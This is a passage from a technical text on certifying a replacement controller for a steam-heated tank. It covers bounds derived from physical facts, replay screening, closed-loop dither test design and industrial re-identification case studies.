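The value of b cannot be determined from the plain record, and the candidate's closed-loop coefficient, 0.90 − 1.5b, depends on it. Two facts about the tank restrict the possible values of b without further data.

Opening a steam valve heats the tank, so b is positive. The tank is also stable without control, since a hotter tank loses more heat, so a is below 1. From the record, a = 0.90 + 0.5b, so b is below 0.2. The candidate's coefficient therefore lies between 0.60 and 0.90, and its variance between 1.56 and 5.26. The incumbent's variance is 5.26, so the candidate is no worse on any plant consistent with these facts. This is the strict guarantee, with a permitted loss of zero, and it requires no dither or plant test.

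Sampling error hardly matters here, because the argument holds for any incumbent coefficient between 0.60 and 1, and a year of data narrows that coefficient to a much smaller range. The argument also holds for a valve that can travel only 3 units either way, because a limited move still pushes the temperature towards the setpoint without overshooting.

Rough figures for the tank improve the bound.

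| What the engineer knows | Range of b | Candidate's coefficient | Lower bound on average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve heats, tank stable | 0 to 0.2 | 0.60 to 0.90 | −5.26 |
| Also, time constant of 1 to 4 hours | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.67 to 0.89 | −4.6 |
| Instead, long-run effect of 1 to 4 degrees per unit of valve | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.70 to 0.80 | −2.8 |

The true long-run effect is 2 degrees, so to get the bound in the last row, the engineer needs to know the effect only to within a factor of two. An energy balance or an experienced operator could often provide an estimate that accurate. The bound is as good as the one from ten days of data with integral action.

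The guarantee covers only a reward that ignores valve movement. If b were close to zero, the candidate would move the valve four times as far as the old controller and gain nothing, so any penalty on movement would make the candidate worse. With a penalty of 0.1 times the squared valve position, the engineer would need to show that b is at least 0.026. The lower bound of 0.03 from the single setpoint change would typically be just enough.

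### How the physical argument can fail

Suppose dead time delays the valve's effect by an extra half hour. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.10, the incumbent's variance is 6.6 and the candidate's is 7.0, because the candidate keeps correcting for deviations that have already changed. With 54 minutes of extra dead time, the candidate makes the temperature oscillate with growing amplitude, while the incumbent remains stable. The engineer therefore also needs an upper limit on the dead time, perhaps from pipe lengths and flow rates or from an earlier step test.

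For a proportional gain K, the new coefficient is 0.90 − (K − 0.5)b. If b can be any value up to 0.2, the guarantee holds for gains from 0.5 to 9.5. Above 10, some of the allowed plants become unstable. The candidate's gain of 2 is well inside the guaranteed range, but an engineer who took the result to mean "more gain is better" could easily choose a gain outside it.

**Persistent disturbances.** A fast tank with a powerful valve can again give the same record if disturbances carry over from step to step. A tank with a = 0.5 and b = 1 gives that record when 90% of each disturbance carries over. It satisfies both physical facts, but the candidate's coefficient would be −1.5. Knowing that the time constant is at least an hour rules out this tank, but not every plant like it. Knowing both ranges in the table rules out every such plant in which the incumbent removes a deviation within one step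 and the persistence in the record comes from the disturbance.

The two basic facts also don't hold for every plant. A tank level integrates, so a equals 1, and a reactor that generates its own heat may be unstable without control.

### Screening a candidate by replaying the record

The simplest replay feeds the recorded temperatures to the candidate and logs the valve moves it computes. This can reveal a reversed sign or a scaling error before anyone connects the controller, but it can't show the temperatures that would have followed those moves. In the example, the replayed moves have a standard deviation of 4.6. If the candidate had been controlling the plant, the standard deviation would have been 3.0, because the candidate would have kept the temperature closer to its setpoint.

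Unfalsified control makes the replay consistent. For each recorded measurement and move, the engineer calculates the setpoint at which the candidate would have made that move. If the candidate had been running with this fictitious setpoint, under the same disturbances and from the same starting state, it would have produced the recorded data. The engineer can therefore check whether the record meets a performance requirement relative to that setpoint. If it doesn't, the engineer can reject the candidate without running it on the plant.

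The method needs no plant model, but the engineer must be able to work back through the candidate controller from each move to a single setpoint. The performance requirement must also apply to any setpoint signal, including the strange ones this calculation produces. Above all, passing the check means only that the record didn't rule the candidate out.

The check rules out very little on the plain record. The candidate moves the valve by −2(y − r), and the recorded move was −0.5y, so the fictitious setpoint r is 0.75y. The tracking error is then 0.25y, a third of the setpoint's movement. For a gain K, this ratio is 0.5/(K − 0.5), so higher gains score better. A gain of 100 would score extremely well, although any gain above 19.5 makes the true plant unstable. Plant B, whose valve has the opposite effect, produces the same record, so each candidate would get the same score there. Replay becomes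 a useful screen once the record includes independent movement of the setpoint or valve.

### Bounds for small changes

An engineer with little physical knowledge could change the controller only slightly. Reinforcement learning has a standard bound for this case:

J(new) ≥ predicted J(new) − 4εγα²/(1−γ)².

Here the prediction assumes that the new controller meets the same states as the old one. α is the largest difference in action probabilities between the two controllers in any state, and ε is the most that a single move can change the expected return. For two deterministic controllers, α equals 1 if their moves differ in any state, however slightly. With γ = 0.99, the bound then subtracts 39,600ε from the predicted return, which is more than the whole range of returns once ε is above about 0.25. In the example, one unit of valve movement at a deviation of 5 changes the return by more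 than 4, so the bound is vacuous.

Control theorists instead measure the change by its effect on the loop. By the small-gain theorem, a stable loop stays stable if the change in controller gain, multiplied by the loop's greatest amplification from valve to temperature, is below one. Suppose the engineer knows only that b lies between −0.2 and 0.2. With the old controller, the amplification is at most 0.2/(1 − 0.90) = 2, so any change in gain smaller than 0.5 keeps the loop stable. This argument also covers dead time if the limit on amplification accounts for it.

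Raising the gain from 0.50 to 0.55 would then put the coefficient at 0.91 or lower, so the average reward could fall by at most 0.55. If b is 0.10, the average reward would rise by 0.24. The change would also add data at a second gain to the historian, but the estimate of b from half a year at each setting would have a standard error of 0.06, so this change, though safe to make without knowing the valve's effect, would reveal little about it.

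## Designing a plant test and pricing its risks

To learn more about the valve, the engineer can move it by amounts that don't depend on the temperature and watch the response. The incumbent keeps running throughout, so the test puts the plant at much less risk than switching to the candidate would.

### Choosing the input and the loop

The engineer should move the input that the candidate will use differently and whose effect can't be determined from the record. In the example, that is the steam valve. If a unit has several such inputs, each needs its own signal, and the signals must not move together, or the test will have the same fault as the routine record.

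The engineer should check the equipment before the test. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, in *MPC*, list badly sized or sticking valves, faulty instruments and poorly placed sensors as problems typically found at this stage, and recommend repairing any valve that sticks by more than about 2%. In the example, the valve needs 40 units of travel for the candidate to act at every deviation up to 10. Two percent of that is 0.8 units, more than the dither's standard deviation of 0.5, so most of the dither might never reach the steam. The engineer should also switch off compression for the signals involved and store the test signal in the historian.

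The next decision is whether to leave the loop closed. In an open-loop test, an operator puts the controller in manual and moves the valve directly. This makes the analysis simpler, and it is the only option on a new plant without a working controller. But holding the valve still raises the variance of the temperature from 5.26 to 10.26, even before any test moves. A test of 625 steps would then add about 26 times as much squared deviation as the same test with the incumbent running. Kuntz, Downs and colleagues (2023), in *An industrial case study on the combined identification and offset-free control*, attribute most of the cost of deploying a model predictive controller to identifying the plant, because open-loop tests are common and make product quality hard to maintain.

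Rivera (2014) warns in *Interactive Closed-Loop System Identification Using ITCLI* that leaving the loop closed also has a drawback, because the controller counteracts the changes made for the test. If the engineer adds 2 units to the valve position and holds them there, the temperature settles 2 degrees higher and the incumbent controller removes 1 unit. With integral action, it would eventually remove both.

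### Choosing the signal

A pseudo-random binary sequence switches between two levels in a pattern that looks random but repeats after a fixed cycle. It is the usual alternative to manual steps.

| Signal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Manual steps | Familiar to operators, and a large response is visible by eye | Slow, and an unrelated upset can coincide with a step |
| Pseudo-random binary sequence | The most information for a given largest move | Only two levels, so it can't show whether the effect is proportional |
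| Normally distributed dither | Covers a range of move sizes | Occasional large moves |
| Setpoint moves | A predictable effect on the temperature | The incumbent's tuning shapes the valve moves |

In the example, the effect of a manual step would be hard to see by eye. A 2-unit step, if held, shifts the temperature by 2 degrees, but ordinary disturbances already give it a standard deviation of 2.3 degrees. The engineer would need a larger step, or many steps and a fitted model.

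A binary signal that switches between −2 and 2 has the same variance as normal dither with a standard deviation of 2, so it estimates the valve's effect equally well. It also never exceeds 2 units, while the normal dither would exceed 6 units once or twice in 625 steps. Normal dither is better for importance weights, because a binary signal leaves the incumbent with only two possible moves at each deviation, and the candidate's move is almost never one of them.

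With the old proportional controller, moving the setpoint is equivalent to moving the valve, and a 4-degree setpoint change shifts the valve by 2 units. With other controllers, how the two compare depends on the tuning. Rivera shows that an aggressive controller weakens the slow part of a signal added at the valve and strengthens the fast part of one added at the setpoint. In his refinery example, a binary signal moves the fuel gas flow to a debutanizer (a distillation column) while the controller keeps regulating the bottom temperature.

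The switching time depends on how fast the plant responds. For a simulated plant with a time constant of one minute, Rivera designs a binary sequence that can switch every 1.4 minutes and repeats after 21 minutes. For the example's two-hour time constant, the scaled sequence can switch every 2.8 hours and repeats after 42 hours.

At ±2 units, such a slow signal would raise the variance of the temperature by about half. Switching at random every six minutes would raise it by only 4% and give a slightly better estimate of b, so fast switching is better for the plant as written. A real tank may have slower effects, such as metal walls that take hours to warm up. The valve's eventual effect would then be larger than its immediate one, and a fast signal would hardly show the difference. An engineer who isn't sure of the dynamics should mix short and long moves.

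The engineer needs to fix the stopping rule before the test begins. It is safe to stop once the standard error of b reaches a target, because the standard error depends on the signal and the number of steps, not on whether the estimate looks favourable. Stopping once the result becomes significant makes a false positive more likely. If the valve had no effect and the engineer tested for one at the 5% level after each of ten equal stretches, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19%.

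A safety stop doesn't cause this problem if it uses only the recorded temperature. Suspending the dither whenever the deviation exceeds 6 would lose about 1% of the steps at a dither of 2, and the estimate of b would stay unbiased.

### Amplitude and length

Let s be the standard deviation of the dither and n the number of steps. At any given temperature, the dither is the only thing that varies the valve position, and each response carries a disturbance with variance 1. The standard error of b is therefore

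1/(s√n).

Dither also adds b²s² to the disturbance variance at each step, which adds b²s²/0.19 to the variance of the temperature. Suppose the engineer wants a standard error of 0.02, a fifth of the true b.

| Dither, s | Steps | Duration | Added output variance | Deviations beyond 10, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 42 days | 0.25% | 1.02 times as frequent |
| 2 | 625 | 2.6 days | 4% | 1.5 times |
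| 10 | 25 | 2.5 hours | 100% | About 160 times |

The last column applies once the temperature has responded fully to the dither. The total added squared deviation is 132 in every row, because quadrupling the dither multiplies the added variance by 16 and divides the number of steps by 16. The plant accumulates the same amount in two and a half hours of ordinary operation. A larger dither therefore shortens the test but raises the peak risk.

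The candidate reduces squared deviation by about 3 units per step, so it would recover the cost of the test in about four and a half hours. That time is the same whatever each unit of squared deviation costs, as long as cost is proportional to squared deviation. It isn't proportional near a trip limit, where one large deviation can shut down the process unit, and that rules out the shortest test.

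The two longer tests have different weaknesses. At a typical deviation of 2.3, the candidate's move differs from the incumbent's by 3.4 units. That is about seven standard deviations of the small dither but fewer than two of the larger one, so the larger dither produces many of the moves that the candidate will make. A 42-day test also leaves more time for the feed, the weather and the plant to change.

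### From the estimate to a bound

The incumbent's record gives a − 0.5b as 0.90, to within 0.0015, and the test gives b as 0.10 ± 0.04 (two standard errors). The candidate's closed-loop coefficient, 0.90 − 1.5b, then lies between 0.69 and 0.81, and its variance between 1.9 and 2.9, compared with 5.26 for the incumbent. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the candidate's average reward is about −2.8. If the engineer distrusted the old record and used only the 625 test steps, the variance range would widen slightly, to between 1.9 and 3.0.

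Importance weighting yields almost no information from the same data, because each of the 41 complete days in the 42-day test still has a weight of practically zero. Even at a dither of 2, a typical day's weight is about 10^−160. The sample is also too small. Even if the candidate had run on all 41 days, the formula of Thomas and colleagues would give a lower bound of only about −25.

The model-based bound is tighter because it holds only if the plant is first-order, the valve acts within one step and has the same effect at every position, and disturbances behave the same way under both controllers.

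The test can check some of this. A signal drawn in advance is independent of the disturbances, so it gives the right b even if the noise model is wrong. The fast tank with b = 1 fitted the routine record when 90% of each disturbance carried over, but its b would lie 45 standard errors from the test's estimate. Half an hour of extra dead time would show up as no response in the first few steps. But the test could still miss a valve that sticks only near the end of its travel.

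Someone who wanted to keep the importance weights could design the test to suit them. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) shows how to do this for recommendation systems, where one decision doesn't affect the next. If the designer knows the new policy and each action's chance of reward, the best data-collecting policy takes each action in proportion to its probability under the new policy times the square root of its chance of reward. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 observations from a policy that favoured promising items gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 from uniform random choices.

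A day on the plant contains 240 decisions, so data suited to the weights would have to come from a controller very close to the candidate. Running the candidate itself for a day would measure its variance without any model, giving 2.3 with a standard error of about 0.4. But if the engineer is wrong about the plant and it is plant B, where opening the valve cools the tank, the candidate would drive the variance towards 20. The dither test would raise the variance there by about 1%, and would show that b is probably negative before anyone switched controllers.

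### Risks and a stated allowance

A test may make the plant perform worse than it would have under the incumbent, so the guarantee has to cover the test too. At a dither of 2 the expected loss is 0.21 per step, but this depends on b, which the engineer doesn't know beforehand. With the physical limit b < 0.2, the expected loss is at most 0.84 per step. The guarantee would then allow an average reward up to 0.84 below the incumbent's for 625 steps, and after that require 95% confidence that the controller in service is no worse than the incumbent. The 0.84 limit is on the expected loss, so a particular test could still lose more by chance.

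The discounted return is a poor measure for this decision. With γ = 0.99, the test lowers it by about 20. The new controller's advantage of 291 begins only after 625 steps, by which time discounting has reduced that advantage to about 0.5. No engineer using this measure would run the test, although the new controller makes up the loss within a day of the changeover. The comparison has to cover the whole time the new controller is likely to stay in service.

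In some commercial software, the user sets an allowance explicitly. The patent application *Apparatus and Methods for Non-Invasive Closed Loop Step Testing* (2020) describes a controller for which the user enters a "giveaway tolerance", the permitted range between a variable's current value and its target. The controller brings variables inside this range and relaxes its economic optimisation for those already within it.

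An average allowance doesn't protect against every harm, and a plant may have little room for a test. The depropanizer at Sasol's refinery in Secunda, South Africa, is a column that separates propane and lighter components from heavier ones. According to Guidi, Larsson and colleagues (2014), in *Autonomous Maintenance of Advanced Process Control*, too high a pressure leads to flaring, and too large a pressure difference across the column floods it. The column works best close to these limits. The controller keeps the pressure difference as near as possible to 40 kPa without exceeding it, so the engineer would have to lower the difference before adding a test signal, and the column would separate somewhat less well until the test ended.

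Off-specification product is the more common cost. A temperature deviation that would go unnoticed in a large storage tank may spoil a batch that goes straight to a customer. A neighbouring controller can also react to the test and pass the disturbance on to other equipment. Its corrections may become part of the measured response, in which case the estimated effect holds only while that controller keeps its present tuning.

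Operators will sometimes intervene, and they should be able to. If they cancel test moves because of something the historian doesn't record, the moves actually made are no longer independent of the disturbances, but the planned signal still is. As long as the plan was stored, the engineer can estimate b without the resulting bias by dividing the planned signal's covariance with the next temperature by its covariance with the valve position.

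The larger dither would wear the valve less, adding about 1,400 units of travel to its normal work, compared with about 5,600 units over 42 days for the small one.

Test results can also become outdated. If fouling later halved the valve's effect to 0.05, the candidate's variance would be 3.6 and the bound of −2.8 would no longer hold, though the incumbent's variance would be even higher, at 6.9. Sotomayor and Odloak put the useful life of a predictive controller's model at two to three years, after which the controller seldom performs as well as it did when new. Some models become outdated sooner. Control Global's *Quicker plant testing and modeling* (2007) reports that process changes at the Mandan refinery in North Dakota invalidated a controller's models after about a year, and operators turned most of the controller off.

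### Tests on working plants

Testing and identification often take more than half the time of a predictive control project, according to Darby and colleagues. At the Mandan refinery, earlier tests on the crude unit had taken 21 days, not counting the modelling. In the new test, software moved 21 inputs at once in largely uncorrelated patterns, with the loops partly open and partly closed. The test took four days, and fitting the models took one more.

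The refinery's engineer agreed the size of the moves with operations staff after looking at the original step tests. He recommended letting the board operators block or resize individual moves, and refitting the models every six hours to adjust the signal. He presented these results at the software supplier's conference, and his account doesn't compare the quality of the old and new models. Rockwell Automation's *Faster Safer and More Accurate Step Testing With Pavilion8*, also a supplier's account, claims a smaller saving of 20 to 30% over manual tests, which it says usually need an engineer's constant attention.

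The best-documented trial was on a reactor at Eastman Chemical's plant in Kingsport, Tennessee, which makes dimethyl terephthalate from terephthalic acid and methanol. The reactor had run for several decades under a predictive controller whose model came from step tests. *An Industrial Case Study on the Combined Identification* describes how Kuntz, Downs and colleagues identified a model of the reactor again without opening the loop.

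The team applied eight setpoint pulses of about 30 minutes, each followed by 30 minutes of rest so that the process could settle. The pulses covered every combination of two levels for the three controlled variables (the reactor temperature and two feed flows). Before the test, the team checked the pulses against historical data to make sure that production wouldn't suffer. The test took about eight hours, and the controller enforced its limits throughout.

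The old model predicted that the temperature would reach its setpoint on pulses where it fell short, while the new model followed the actual response closely. Fitting the new model still took judgement, because a first version matched the test data well but had spurious wiggles in its step response, probably because it had been fitted to fast disturbances. The team removed the wiggles by regularisation, which penalises large coefficients.

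Kuntz and colleagues then compared the two models in the same controller by repeating the eight pulses with the old model on one day and the new model on another. The average tracking error, measured roughly as the square of the temperature error, was 38% lower with the new model.

One day for each model is a small sample, and the disturbances may have differed between the days. On the example plant, eight hours would give only about eight independent readings of the squared deviation, too few to detect a 38% difference. The Eastman reactor settles much faster, so each day gives more information, but the 38% has no confidence interval. There is stronger evidence in a repeated failure of the old model, which missed certain temperature setpoints during both the identification test and the comparison. The new model fixed this. The case shows that an eight-hour closed-loop test can produce a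 better controller, but the test didn't certify that controller in advance, since the team measured the improvement by running it.

### Least-costly experiments

So far the target of 0.02 for the standard error has been arbitrary. Application-oriented experiment design sets the target by what the model will be used for. *Application Set Approximation in Optimal Input Design for Model Predictive Control* (Ebadat, Annergren and colleagues, 2013) measures how much control performance a given model error would lose. The test then only has to be accurate enough to keep the estimate within the set of models that meet the control specification. On a realistic plant this set has an awkward shape, so the usual method approximates the performance loss with a quadratic function.

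In the example, where the closed-loop coefficient under the incumbent is 0.90, the candidate is no worse for any b between 0 and 1.2, so the engineer only has to show that b is positive. A standard error of 0.03 gives a 95% chance of showing this at 95% confidence, and a dither of 2 reaches that standard error in 27 hours instead of 2.6 days. If the reward includes the earlier penalty of 0.1 on the squared valve position, b must be at least 0.026, and the test takes about 49 hours.

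Once the required accuracy is known, the designer looks for the signal that achieves it at the lowest cost. Annergren, Larsson and colleagues (2015), in *Application-Oriented Input Design in System Identification*, note that "cost" can mean many things. If it means added squared deviation, random dither is a poor choice in the example. A signal that alternates between +2 and −2 at every step gives nearly the same accuracy for b with one nineteenth of the added squared deviation, because each move largely cancels the effect of the one before.

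That cheaper test is reliable only if the assumed model is correct. If the valve took one extra step to act, each response would coincide with a move of the opposite sign. The engineer would then estimate b as about −0.10 and reject a good candidate, or in plant B accept a bad one. A random signal costs more but reveals the delay.

Hu and colleagues use persistent excitation to state how varied a signal has to be. A signal is persistently exciting of order n if no fixed weighted sum of n successive values is always zero. The alternating signal has order one, since any two successive values add up to zero. Where the routine data fail the informativity test, the order of the added signal must exceed γ, the number from that test. For the proportional incumbent, γ is 1, so the alternating signal does not meet the condition, while random dither meets it for any order.

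### Recursive design under output limits

A least-costly design requires knowledge of the plant, which the test is meant to provide. Hu and colleagues get around this by redesigning the signal at every step. The user sets limits on the size of the test moves and on the perturbation, which is the part of the output's movement that the test causes.

1. Collect some readings without a test signal (200 in the paper's simulations) and fit a first model.
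2. Use the model to predict how much of the perturbation from earlier test moves will remain when the next move takes effect.
3. Calculate the range of moves that keeps both the move and the perturbation within their limits. If there is none, make no test move.
4. Choose the end of the range that is expected to reduce the errors in the model's parameters more.
5. Update the model with the new reading and return to step 2.

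The information is a convex quadratic function of the move, so the best move is always at one end of the range. Each step therefore takes one formula and no numerical search.

In the example, the perturbation at each step is 0.90 times its last value plus 0.1 times the test move. Suppose the perturbation may not exceed half a degree in either direction, the valve may not be moved more than 4 units either way, and earlier moves have left a perturbation of 0.3 degrees. By the next step 0.27 degrees will remain, so the move has to lie between −7.7 and 2.3. The valve limit narrows this range to between −4 and 2.3, and the algorithm picks one of its two ends.

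Doing nothing is always permissible here, because the perturbation shrinks by itself. If a plant overshoots, there may be no permissible move. For one of the two simulated plants, a permissible move could be guaranteed at every step only if the perturbation limit was at least 5.14 times the largest test move.

On the other simulated plant, they compared the recursive design with an ordinary binary sequence over 100 runs, with test moves of up to 0.3 and a setpoint of 1. The binary sequence often pushed the output more than 25% of the setpoint away from where it would have been without the test. The recursive design produced a similarly accurate model with much smaller perturbations, though the estimates improved more slowly under the tightest limits.

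The limits aren't guarantees, though. They rely on the current model, which is poor at first, and early perturbations exceeded them, especially when the limit was tight. In the example, if b were twice its estimated value, the perturbation would be twice what the algorithm calculated. The limits also don't account for ordinary disturbances, which can carry the temperature past a trip point even without a test.

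Each move also depends on the latest measurement, and so on the latest disturbance, which is a statistical drawback. Hu and colleagues prove that one can still identify the plant from the data if the model structure, including the noise model, is right. An engineer who doubts the noise model would do better with a signal drawn in advance.

### Excitation inside the controller

A predictive controller already plans its moves within limits, so it is a natural place to add a test signal. Most predictive controllers have an upper layer that calculates the most profitable steady state and a lower layer that steers the plant towards it. Sotomayor and Odloak compared three ways to add the signal, in 4,500-minute tests (just over three days) on a simulated depropanizer. One method switches the sign of the weights in the upper layer's objective, another adds the signal to the targets passed to the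 lower layer, and the conventional method adds it to the controller's output.

Both internal methods gave good models. The conventional method gave a generally poorer model, with a clear bias in one of the four gains. Switching the weights is also the simplest method to install, because operators can already adjust them without changing the controller's code.

In *Model predictive control with integrated experiment design for output error systems*, Larsson, Annergren and colleagues have the controller minimise its usual objective at each step, but only over moves that will make the data informative enough. The test disturbs the plant only as much as is needed to reach the required accuracy. Guidi and colleagues say that the resulting model is guaranteed, with high probability, to meet the performance requirements. This guarantee resembles safe policy improvement, but it holds only if the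 plant belongs to the assumed class of models.

Larsson, Rojas and colleagues (2015) tested this method on an industrial depropanizer column during normal operation. *Experimental evaluation of model predictive control with excitation (MPC-X)* reports that the re-identified models improved performance in every experiment, and that some implementation problems arose. As at Eastman, this evidence came from running the new models.

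Dual control takes the idea furthest by choosing each move both for its immediate effect on the output and for what it will teach about the plant, to improve later control. In principle it needs no separate test, because the controller experiments whenever the expected benefit outweighs the harm to current control. The exact calculation is intractable for almost any real plant, because it must cover everything the controller might learn from every possible sequence of moves. *An application-oriented approach to dual control with excitation for closed-loop identification* offers approximations that a computer can handle and tries them in two simulated examples.

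Dual control also changes what the engineer must certify, because a controller that keeps revising its model has no fixed gain. A bound calculated for u = −2y therefore doesn't cover how the controller will behave next month. A separate test, with a fixed signal and a planned end, leaves the candidate controller unchanged while the engineer calculates the bound.
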